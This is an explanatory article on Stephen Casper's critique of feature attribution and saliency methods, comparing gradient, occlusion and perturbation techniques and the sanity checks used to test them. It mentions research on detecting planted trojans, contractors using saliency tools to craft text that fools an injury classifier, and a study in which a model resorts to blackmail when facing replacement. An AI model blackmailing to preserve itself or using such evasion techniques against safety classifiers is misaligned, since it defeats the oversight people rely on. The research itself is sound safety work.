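# Stephen Casper's "EIS IV" critique of feature attribution and saliency research

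## What feature attribution is, and Casper's case against it

Feature attribution, or saliency, is a family of methods for explaining what a trained neural network did with a particular input. If an image classifier labels a photograph "dog", an attribution method gives each pixel a score for its influence on that label. The scores make up an attribution map, which researchers usually draw as a heat map over the picture. These methods are a good part of interpretability, the field that tries to make neural networks understandable to people. There are many hundreds of papers on them, and some people use "explainability" to refer almost entirely to feature attribution.

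In February 2023 Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, published a critique of that literature on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The post, "EIS IV: A Spotlight on Feature Attribution/Saliency", is the fourth of twelve in his Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. Casper argues in the sequence that interpretability research has produced many papers but very few tools that engineers use, and he treats attribution as a good example of this problem.

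### How the methods compute their scores

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define feature attribution for a network that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$, such as the pixels of an image, and returns one score per class. The user picks a class, and the method returns a number $R_i$ for each feature $x_i$, which is that feature's contribution to the class's score. In most methods, a positive number means that the feature raised the score, and a negative number means that it lowered the score. The difficulty is that "contribution" has several reasonable definitions.

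Write $f(x)$ for the score of the chosen class. The simplest definition is the plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from the linear case. If a classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the size of the weight is a fair measure of how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but in the close neighbourhood of any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives of the score:

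$$R_i = \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

A pixel scores high when a tiny change to it would change the output a lot. For colour images, the method takes the largest value across the colour channels. It takes little compute, because a single backward pass through the network, an operation already used in training, produces the whole map.

The restriction to tiny changes causes trouble, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed with a function of one variable:

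$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Here $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, a standard building block of neural networks, equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the derivative is therefore 0, so the plain gradient gives $x$ no influence, even though $x$ is the only input that can have produced the output of 1.

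Their remedy, integrated gradients, requires a reference input $x'$ that stands for the absence of evidence, such as an all-black image. (Papers on the method call it a "baseline", a word that Casper uses for something else.) The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference input to the actual one, then multiplies by the distance that each feature has moved:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

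In the example, with $x' = 0$, the line runs through the points $2\alpha$. The derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a score of 1. This agrees with a general property of the method called completeness, which means that the scores of all features add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. The choice of reference input matters a good deal, because a pixel that already has its reference value gets a score of 0 however heavily the network relies on it. With a black reference image, for example, every black pixel gets a score of 0.

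Occlusion does without derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded what happened to the classifier's output at each position. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives the formula

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \odot (1 - m_i))$$

where $m_i$ is a mask with value 1 on patch $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so that the patch goes to zero and the rest of the image stays as it was. Where patches overlap, Captum, the software library that supplied the methods for Casper's own test, averages the differences for each pixel. In the one-variable example, removing the input means setting it to 0, and $f(2) - f(0) = 1$. A photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, from the 2013 paper, gives a better feel for the method. When the grey square hid the dog's face,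 the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball was still in view the network's answer became "tennis ball".

So for a function simple enough to draw by hand, integrated gradients and occlusion give the input full credit and the plain gradient gives it none. All three are calculated correctly, but they measure different quantities. Ancona and colleagues call a method local if it describes how the output responds to infinitesimal changes around the input, and global if it describes the effect of a feature's presence compared with a reference. They illustrate this with two investments that return 1.05 and 10 times the money put in. Locally, the second matters far more, which is what someone deciding where to put the next dollar needs to know. But with 1,000 dollars in the first and 10 in the second, the first contributes 1,050 dollars to the total and the second only 100, so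 someone explaining the present balance needs these global numbers.

Global methods can also disagree with one another when there is more than one variable. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the line from the reference to the point. Occlusion gives each variable full credit, because removing either one sends the output to zero, so its scores add up to twice the output. Shapley values, which come from the economics of cost-sharing and average over every order in which the variables could be added, split the credit equally.

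| Method | One-variable example, $x = 2$ | $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3): $x_1$ | $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3): $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one variable at a time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring their own method's answer to the Shapley one is somewhat subjective. Results also depend on the settings within a single method. Ancona and colleagues found that occlusion maps of the same image changed with the size of the grey patch, and focused on the main subject only when the patches were large.

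### The standard: is it useful to an engineer?

Because several definitions are defensible, nobody can check a new method against a single right answer. Sundararajan and colleagues faced this problem in 2017 and reported that no empirical test they could think of would distinguish a fault in the attribution method from a fault in the model or an artefact of tampering with the input. They instead derived their method from axioms, which state properties that any attribution ought to have.

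In EIS III, the third post of the sequence, Casper calls evaluation the central problem of interpretability and proposes judging interpretations by how useful they are. He means useful in the ordinary engineering sense. In a May 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described the appeal of interpretability for safety as finding bugs and guiding their repair. By his standard, a tool is valuable if it competitively helps a person or an automated process predict how a model will respond to new inputs of interest, control the model by guiding edits to it, or replace the model with something simpler that does the same job, such as a short program or a decision tree.

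In the eleventh post, Casper returned to these three uses and suggested what a benchmark for each might involve. A benchmark for prediction could involve designing adversarial inputs (inputs altered to make the model fail) and detecting trojans, which are faults that someone deliberately plants in a model and that a particular input feature, the trigger, activates. A benchmark for control could involve implanting or removing a trojan cleanly, and one for replacement could involve reconstructing the function that a network had learned to imitate.

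An example in EIS III shows how much evidence Casper demands. Suppose a researcher generates a picture of what excites one neuron in an image classifier, and the picture looks like dogs. Casper treats the idea that the neuron detects dogs as a hypothesis. If the neuron then responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs, he still considers the evidence weak, because the neuron could be doing something more complicated. He is satisfied only if removing the neuron makes the network unable to recognise dogs, including dogs in unfamiliar kinds of picture, while leaving all its other abilities intact.

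The word "competitively" matters as much as the three uses, and Casper explains it with a parable in *EIS II*, the second post. The parable is based on a real failure in 2015, when users found that a Google vision system often labelled Black people as gorillas. Alice, a highly skilled researcher, studies the inside of the network, finds the neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and writes a paper with five kinds of evidence for her account. When someone edits the network as her account suggests, it starts to label many gorillas as humans. Bob knows nothing about neural networks. He looks at the training data, notices how few Black people are in it, and proposes retraining on more representative data, which mostly solves the problem. Casper concludes that engineers must compare simple and complex tools by the same standard. If inspecting the dataset solves the problem,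 it is better than the sophisticated analysis, regardless of how much researchers learn about networks from either.

The story is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often Bob wins. One commenter on the post pointed out that Google's actual fix, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. Another objected to grading on a single curve, arguing that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars on every count except promise, and that it may have been wise to judge them gently for a while. That is a fair point about a young technology, but it is a weaker defence of attribution, since the plain gradient and occlusion papers were both about nine years old when Casper wrote.

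### The argument of the post

Casper's first complaint is that researchers often judge these methods just by looking at the maps. He gives the example of a 2021 paper in which Pan and colleagues sped up image models by skipping redundant patches of the picture, then presented the remaining patches as an attribution map. They wrote that their maps could "obviously better" interpret parts of objects than rival maps. Casper printed the comparison and said he did not find it obvious at all.

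His other example, by Ismail and colleagues in the same year, does use numbers. They trained networks with an added penalty that encourages sparser, cleaner maps, then measured how well the maps covered all the features needed for classification and no others. Casper objects that this score is close to what the training already optimised, that the only comparison was with a random baseline, and that nothing connects a better score to anything an engineer wants.

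Both papers come from a small survey in EIS III. Casper avoided cherry-picking by taking every paper with "interpretability" in its title from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, the largest in AI. There were four, and he found none of their evaluations convincing from an engineer's point of view. Four papers are a small sample, though, and the search would miss papers with "attribution" or "saliency" in the title instead. His broader reason for distrusting judgement by eye doesn't depend on the survey. People approve of explanations they can easily understand, so a field that selects for approval will get methods suited to simple mechanisms, and the faults that worry safety researchers are unlikely to be simple.

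Casper next argues that attribution methods do badly when researchers do test them. He cites work by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in which some maps seemed no more revealing than an edge detector's output. In his own trojan test, only one of 16 methods, occlusion, consistently beat a blank map. He interprets studies of whether maps help predict a network's responses as showing that some methods usually fail and the others succeed only occasionally.

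Better methods could fix all of those problems. Casper considers his remaining objection more fundamental because it would apply even to a perfect attribution map. An attribution map describes how a model treated an input that somebody already has, but the failures he cares about most come from off-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the available data. A trojan is a prime example, since its trigger need not occur anywhere in the dataset. For this reason, the benchmark in EIS III, in which people tried to identify planted triggers, covered nine feature synthesis methods and no attribution methods. Feature synthesis builds new inputs that provoke a chosen behaviour, so it can find a trigger that no one has collected.

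He also argues that attribution maps are redundant. Anyone who can compute them must already have inputs to compute them on. That person could run the model on those inputs, see which ones it gets wrong and look for what they have in common. Casper calls this exemplar analysis and argues that it would reveal the same things as the maps. This is the same approach Bob used, but with test inputs instead of training data.

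The claim about reach is partly true by definition, since each map belongs to one input, but maps can still help somewhat with new inputs. Suppose the maps for fifty chest X-rays all highlight a label that one hospital prints in the corner. A reader could predict that pasting the label onto an X-ray from outside the data will shift the diagnosis. Casper's wording allows for small extrapolations like this, since he says only that maps cannot help to extrapolate "very far off distribution". He is worried about triggers that appear in none of the X-rays, and maps give no hint of those.

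The redundancy claim is weaker. It is empirical, but Casper offers no experiment for it and says he knows of no paper that makes the comparison. There is also some reason to doubt the strong form he gives it. If every Pomeranian in a test set appeared with a ball, inspecting the model's correct answers could not show whether it had relied on the dog or the ball, but covering each in turn could. Occlusion, one of the methods Casper criticizes, does this by running the model on altered images that are not in the test set. It therefore already does a little of what he asks for, though only with inputs close to a real image. People may still not learn more from such maps in practice. Casper allows one exception to his pessimism, a 2022 project by Ziegler and colleagues in which attributions helped people construct inputs that fooled a language classifier.

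### What attribution research would have to show

Casper doesn't list what would change his mind, but three requirements follow from the post and EIS III taken together. The grouping is not his.

An attribution method would have to beat trivial baselines that don't use the model, such as an edge detector or a blank map. This low bar rules out methods whose maps could have come from the picture alone, but a method that clears it may still be useless.

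Feature attribution would also have to beat exemplar analysis, which means studying a model's inputs and outputs directly. People with attribution maps would have to learn something about the model that people without them would miss, given the same inputs and outputs and the same amount of time. Most evaluations compare one attribution method with another, so even careful ones cannot show whether the maps provide this advantage.

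The method would also have to compete with whatever else an engineer might try on a real task, meaning one of the three uses in EIS III. Casper wrote in the eleventh post that the best tools will be automatable and cheap to use, so a success that takes weeks of expert labour counts for less. A method that fully met this requirement would have little left to prove on the other two, because a fair comparison would already include an engineer who just looks at the data.

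EIS XII, the summary that closes the sequence, adds that attribution maps have indirect uses, a qualification missing from the original post. Casper's example is regularisation, which here means adding a penalty during training that pushes a network towards maps that pick out specific input features more clearly. According to a line of papers he describes in EIS IX, networks trained this way also become more robust to adversarial inputs. For the plain gradient, this is partly because a small change $\delta$ to the input moves the score by roughly the gradient times $\delta$, so a penalty that shrinks the gradient also limits how much damage a small change can do. This works without anyone looking at a map, so it doesn't affect Casper's main target, the use of attribution maps to teach people something about a model. But it does mean that research on attribution can be useful to engineers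 even if he is right about that.

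## The case for feature attribution

The best evidence for attribution comes from researchers who published before Casper's post, or who published later for reasons other than replying to it. Their results are still relevant to his claims, especially his claim that people could learn what attributions show them from a model's test inputs instead. He discusses one of these successes as the only example he knew of in which attributions taught people something truly new about a model.

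### The exception Casper grants

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to build a text classifier that would almost never miss an injury in fan fiction. The team, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used injuries as a simple stand-in for catastrophic failures. The classifier read four sentences of a story and estimated how likely the last was to introduce a new injury. The team hired contractors to write passages that contained an injury but got a low score, then trained the classifier on those passages.

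To speed this up, they built a tool with two aids. The first highlighted in yellow the tokens (words or pieces of words) that were most likely to affect the score. The saliency scores were plain gradients with respect to the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. The second aid was a menu that opened when the user clicked on a token and listed replacements from a language model, sorted by how far each would lower the score. In one session reproduced in the paper, someone lowered the score of a passage about searching a building for a hundred bodies from 0.67 to 0.002 in 23 minutes, using both suggested replacements and edits by hand.

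Contractors took an average of 20 minutes to fool the original classifier without the tool and 13 minutes with it. For the final classifier, which the team had retrained on all the earlier attacks, the averages were 44 and 26 minutes. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either comparison, so the time savings of 35% and 41% are probably real.

Test inputs would have been a poor substitute for the tool here. In a random sample of about 100,000 passages, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original classifier missed two of them. Exemplar analysis of that sample would have had only two failures to study, whereas a contractor with the tool produced a new one every 13 minutes. But contractors without any map also produced new failures, only more slowly, so the maps' benefit was at most the time saved.

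They may deserve less than that, because the experiment switched both aids on or off together. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (Ziegler, 2022), a follow-up post that September, acknowledged that the team had not analysed the effect of individual tools, such as the saliency highlighting. It also described how a colleague built an especially blatant failure by going over the text several times and swapping in the best replacement for many of the words. The menu seems to have helped with this more than the highlighting did. The menu is close to a perturbation-based method, since it ranks changes to the input by their effect on the output, but it doesn't produce a map.

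According to Casper, Ziegler and colleagues concluded that their technique is difficult to scale. The limitation they call serious is that the results depend on who is attacking. Most of the contractors' passages described indirect injuries and were fairly borderline. A researcher using the same tool found one in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly, but it took about an hour of attempts.

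Later in 2023, Casper, Li and colleagues' *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* added two older uses of attribution to find bugs in language models, and described all three as limited to guiding local searches for adversarial text. One is TextBugger, a 2018 attack by Jinfeng Li and colleagues. The other is a 2019 method by Ren and colleagues that applies occlusion to text, replacing each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recording how far the probability of the correct class falls. The method combines that fall with the effect of the best available synonym into a score for each word, then swaps in the synonyms in order of score until the classifier makes a mistake.

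Both attacks run without human involvement. Casper had suggested that an automated version of Ziegler's method could be useful for diagnostics in the future, and much of this automation already existed. Ziegler's contractors added judgement about meaning. They could rewrite a passage freely and still be sure that it contained an injury, which a synonym list can't guarantee.

### Shortcuts that nobody had noticed

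*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) provides a stronger counterexample to Casper's redundancy claim. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) The paper compares a deep network with an image classifier that uses Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small patches of an image. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy on the test set of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs.

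The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output backwards, dividing it among the inputs of each stage until it reaches the pixels. The pixels' scores add up to the output, a form of the completeness property that integrated gradients also have.

The maps highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they highlighted the lower left corner of certain images, where there was a small tag with the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

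Lapuschkin and colleagues checked this without the maps. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell significantly, while the deep network's barely changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". Maps of existing images had therefore led to a correct prediction about a new kind of image. This was a small extrapolation, like the one from the hospital label on the chest X-rays.

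Looking at examples could have revealed the tag, which is visible to anyone who looks through enough horse pictures, but researchers had used the dataset for years without noticing it. Noticing it also wouldn't have shown whether a particular model relied on it, since the deep network ignored the tag in the same pictures. A careful analyst could have compared the Fisher vector classifier's accuracy on horses with and without tags, but only after suspecting the tag, and the maps gave researchers a reason to suspect it. This is an advantage over exemplar analysis, though nobody ran the two approaches side by side here.

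Reading maps one at a time is slow, and people tend to see what they expect. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore computed maps for a whole class of images and let a clustering algorithm group the ones that looked alike. For the Fisher vector classifier's horses, the method returned four groups:

- maps that highlighted a horse and rider
- maps that highlighted a source tag in a portrait-format picture
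- maps that highlighted a source tag in a landscape-format picture
- maps that highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding

A person then had to look at only a few maps from each group.

The clustering also exposed a fault in the deep network, which had seemed sound. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. Exemplar analysis would probably have missed it too, because the padding isn't part of the photographs a person would look through.

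Other results in the paper are weaker evidence for attribution. A network that played Atari Pinball had learned to score indefinitely by nudging the table, and its maps gave no weight to the flippers. The researchers looked at those games more closely because of the maps, but anyone who watched the network play could have noticed the strategy.

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, a 2024 paper from MIT, remove the human reader almost entirely. For each image they take a region $H_i$ that a person would consider relevant, such as the box around a labelled object, and the region $S_i$ where the attribution map is strongest. One of their two measures is the overlap between the regions, divided by the total area that they cover together:

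$$\mathrm{IoU}_i = \frac{|H_i \cap S_i|}{|H_i \cup S_i|}$$

The other metric checks only whether the highest-scoring point lies inside the human region. Averaging either metric over a dataset gives one number per model, which made it practical to study 195 image classifiers.

One controlled test compared two networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits with a small coloured square added. The colour indicated the digit in the first network's training data but was random in the second's. Both networks were more than 98% accurate on test images where the colour matched the digit. The highest-scoring point of the gradient map fell on the digit in only 4.8% of images for the first network, compared with 69.9% for the second. The first network's accuracy dropped to 46.1% when the colours became random, which confirms that it had relied on them.

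This shows that the measure can detect a shortcut that nobody has named in advance. But Bang and colleagues planted the coloured squares themselves, and in a second experiment, on smiling faces, they exaggerated an existing link between hair colour and smiling, so they already knew about both faults. The method also needs somebody to have marked the relevant region, and a low score has more than one possible cause. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, give the example of a classifier that recognises a fridge partly from the microwave near it. An accurate map would highlight the microwave and score lower as a result. A low average is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but isn't enough to show that the model is wrong.

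Some researchers go further and use maps to correct the model. In explanatory interactive learning, they train a network so that its maps agree with human explanations, or with general expectations such as sparsity. *QAPR 3 interpretability guided training of neural nets*, a review on the Alignment Forum, notes that maps need so little compute that researchers can use them to supervise a whole training run this way. This is closer to the regularisation Casper accepts as an indirect use than to the reading of maps he criticises.

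### A result that a laboratory could check

The maps in the cases so far revealed something about a model, but Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2023) wanted to learn about chemistry in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*. They measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, trained graph neural networks on the results, and used them to predict the activity of about 12 million other compounds. For promising molecules, a search algorithm then removed atoms and bonds step by step to look for a small fragment that the networks still predicted to be active.

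That procedure is perturbation-based, since it alters one input and records the output. It returns a fragment instead of a score for every atom, so it counts as attribution only loosely, as a map that assigns each atom a 1 or 0. The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that the active ones were concentrated in the structural classes the fragments had suggested. One class worked against drug-resistant *S. aureus* in mice.

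Few attribution results have had such a demanding test, and the outcome is useful. It is harder to tell how much the fragments contributed to it. The networks' predictions did the first and largest part of the filtering, and a chemist could also have compared the highest-scoring molecules to look for shared structures, which would be exemplar analysis applied to compounds. The study also supports a different use from the one Casper cares about most, which is revealing where a model is wrong. The fragments helped because the model was right about the chemistry.

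### Attribution in current language models

A language model's prediction depends on what it learned in training and on its input text. In a February lecture, Sarti (2026) used the terms "input attribution" and "feature attribution" only for methods that trace importance back to the input. For models that reason in writing before they answer, this input includes the reasoning they have written so far, so researchers can ask which of the model's own sentences influenced what it did next.

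In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how much certain sentences in a model's written reasoning influence what it does. In their scenarios, a model acting as an office assistant sometimes resorts to blackmail when it faces replacement. Its reasoning often includes sentences about self-preservation, which look like the motive. The researchers had the model continue many times from the point where such a sentence appeared, both with the sentence and with something else in its place, and compared what the model did. The self-preservation sentences had little effect on whether it went on to blackmail.

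After a sentence is deleted, the model may write the same thought again a few lines later. Their check dealt with this by resampling until similar content stayed out of the rest of the reasoning, and then measuring the effect. Some planning statements were hard to remove this way but had large effects once they were gone.

The method descends from occlusion, with fresh continuations in place of a grey square. It bears directly on the redundancy claim because a person who only read the transcripts, which is the language-model version of exemplar analysis, would naturally have taken the stated motive for the real one. Like occlusion, the method is a controlled experiment, in this case on the model's text. Someone could fairly object that it is nothing more than that, but the objection suggests that the methods with the best record are the ones that work most like experiments.

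### Explanations that the law requires

Casper ends his post by asking readers whether attribution could have a place in governance, and mentions Recital 71 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Under that recital, people subject to certain automated decisions should be able to obtain an explanation. Speaking to Filan, the host of AXRP, he granted that interpretability tools could help determine legal accountability and called that "great", but added that it probably wouldn't "save us all". Although he was speaking of interpretability in general, his comments suggest that he and the defenders of attribution may not disagree much about this use.

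Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but aren't binding by themselves. Article 15 of the GDPR is binding, and it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted it in February 2025, in case C-203/22, after a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the company behind the check must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula is not enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result could be. For many high-risk systems, Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. An attribution map of a credit file could help with the main elements, but a bare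 list of scores would probably satisfy neither rule. Occlusion comes closest to the Court's suggestion, because it measures how the result changes when the data change. An unfaithful map would fail even if it looked clear, because the explanation has to describe what the company actually did.

A lender could also follow the Court's suggestion without any attribution method, by rerunning the model with a higher income or a shorter list of debts. So even here, attribution has a simple competitor of the kind Casper has in mind.

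### Are the known failures only about gradients?

One defence against the edge-detector comparison is that it applies only to particular methods. Jessica Cooper, who now publishes as Jessica Rumbelow, and her colleagues made this argument in print two years before Casper's post. They wrote that some methods that depend on a network's internals had proven unreliable, and singled out guided backpropagation and deconvnet, two variants of the plain gradient that alter the signal as it passes back through the network. They argued that perturbation-based methods have a direct interpretation because each score corresponds to observable changes in the input and output.

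The first half of this is right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that guided backpropagation failed their tests. But the plain gradient passed, so the tests don't separate gradient-based methods from perturbation-based ones. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) states that perturbation-based methods comply with such checks "by principle". They use only the model's outputs, so if randomising the weights ruins the outputs, it ruins the map as well. This is true, but passing a test that a method can't fail is weak evidence for the method, and its map may still explain poorly why a working model answered as it did.

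Perturbation-based methods also have problems of their own. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, examined RISE, a popular method that covers an image with many random masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$ and averages them, giving more weight to masks that leave the class score high:

$$R = \frac{1}{pN} \sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_k)\, M_k$$

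Here $p$ is the average share of the image that a mask leaves visible. With enough masks, two independent runs should give nearly the same map. Brunke and colleagues ran the method three times per image with 32,768 masks, about four times as many as its inventors used, and the maps converged for only 389 of 1,000 images. That figure depends on the threshold the researchers chose for how similar the maps had to be. For one picture of goldfish, the maps converged when the masks hid 90% of the image instead of half.

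Even when RISE's maps converged, they depended on what it used to fill the hidden parts of the image. Brunke and colleagues tried several fillings, including black, grey, white and a blurred copy of the image. With one filling, the map for a picture of a bird highlighted its left wing, and with another, its feet. Both maps correctly record how the model responded to the altered pictures, but a user who wants to know why it recognised the bird in the original has no obvious way to choose between them.

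Plain occlusion avoids the randomness, but the user still has to choose the patch size and what to fill the patch with. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the model has to be run thousands of times. Their method starts with large overlapping patches and subdivides only those that matter, which made it more than 20 times faster than earlier perturbation-based methods and removed most of the settings. They still had to choose a fill, and used the average colour of each patch.

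Casper's trojan test gives the argument partial support. Occlusion did well in it, but the five other perturbation-based methods failed along with the gradients.

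## Do attribution maps show what the network used?

Nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained network relied on, so researchers can't directly check whether an attribution map is right. Some have instead destroyed what the network learned and checked whether the map changes. Others, including Casper, have planted a fault in the network and checked whether the map points to it.

### Destroying what the network learned

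In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues used two tests to check whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing learned was left. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network on them. This network can still reach more than 95% accuracy on its training data by memorising it, but it does no better than chance on new images. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produces the same map of a scan as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the map doesn't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

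Like the plain gradient, Grad-CAM passed both tests. It makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, using gradients to weight the patterns the layer detects. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same in the weight test, no matter how much of the network was random, and still highlighted plausible parts of the picture in the label test. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, also failed.

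Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In the map for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores also stayed similar. But when they kept the plus and minus signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The map did depend on the network, but mostly through the signs, which a heat map of absolute values does not show.

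To explain why a random network would outline a bird, they worked through a tiny network that slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ across a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Its gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{u,v \,\in\, \{-1,0,1\}} w_{uv}\, a_{i+u,\,j+v}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU lets the signal through and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region $a$ is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the gradient usually changes with it. The map therefore tends to trace edges whatever numbers the filter contains. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input, as integrated gradients roughly does with a black reference image, have a further reason to look like the picture, because the picture is one of the two factors.

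Casper's post reprints an illustration that sets several attribution maps beside the output of an edge detector. The likeness shows that people can't tell by eye whether a map depends on the model. Any particular map may still depend on it, since a network may really rely on outlines, and an accurate map of that network would also look like edges. The 2018 randomisation tests can distinguish these cases, and Casper doesn't mention that two of the methods passed them. The tests didn't include occlusion.

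### Is the test fair?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may have biased the weight test. Each image in the standard dataset of handwritten digits contains only a digit, so a random network may respond mainly to the digit, as a trained network does. The maps for the two networks would then look alike even if the method described both faithfully. Photographs of a single centred object could have the same effect.

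They therefore built tasks in which only part of the picture matters. In one, each image paired photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the first group. They trained a network on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted the espresso and ignored the baboon, while the maps for a random network covered both. In another task, they added shapes to pictures of digits and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. The maps again highlighted the object each network was trained to identify.

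So guided backpropagation maps do depend on the model on some tasks. But the evidence is mainly example maps compared by eye, and it doesn't overturn the 2018 result for ordinary photographs. Someone debugging a photo classifier would still get nearly the same guided backpropagation map if the network had learned nothing. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a debugging method has to depend on the model. They worry that this condition is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both methods they tried could meet it on a suitable task.

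Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring and to the randomisation itself. Several of them helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which does poorly on the test, so they had a stake in the outcome. Their argument about scoring is easy to check, however. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$, called SSIM, compares them patch by patch and includes the factor

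$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and the factor is close to zero too. Pure noise therefore gets an almost perfect result, and a noisy method like the plain gradient has an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

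Randomising a network from the top down also preserves some of its behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on the lake, however random the upper layers are, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

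This is a good explanation of why a sound method's maps might change only a little when part of a network is random. But it doesn't explain why guided backpropagation's maps stay similar when every layer is random, because no learned layers remain to account for the similarity. Binder and colleagues also report that guided backpropagation beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients on a different test, in which they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred copies and measured how far the class score fell. But they didn't test an edge detector, which ignores the network and might also have done well because objects have plenty of edges.

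The randomisation test is still useful as a yes-or-no check, which is how Binder and colleagues recommend using it. If a method's maps stay the same when the whole network is randomised, the method is a poor choice for debugging that network on those images, but a method that passes may still be wrong. Researchers continue to draw conclusions from a pass that the test can't establish. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports low similarity after randomisation for maps from its own image model and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

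Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, extend the worry to interpretability research as a whole. Their title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. They list feature attribution among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks, but their evidence for this is the 2018 paper. They also cite later work in which small changes to an input altered gradient-based maps while the prediction stayed the same. Their own demonstration uses other techniques on a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. They found internal activity that correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier could partly predict this from the activity.

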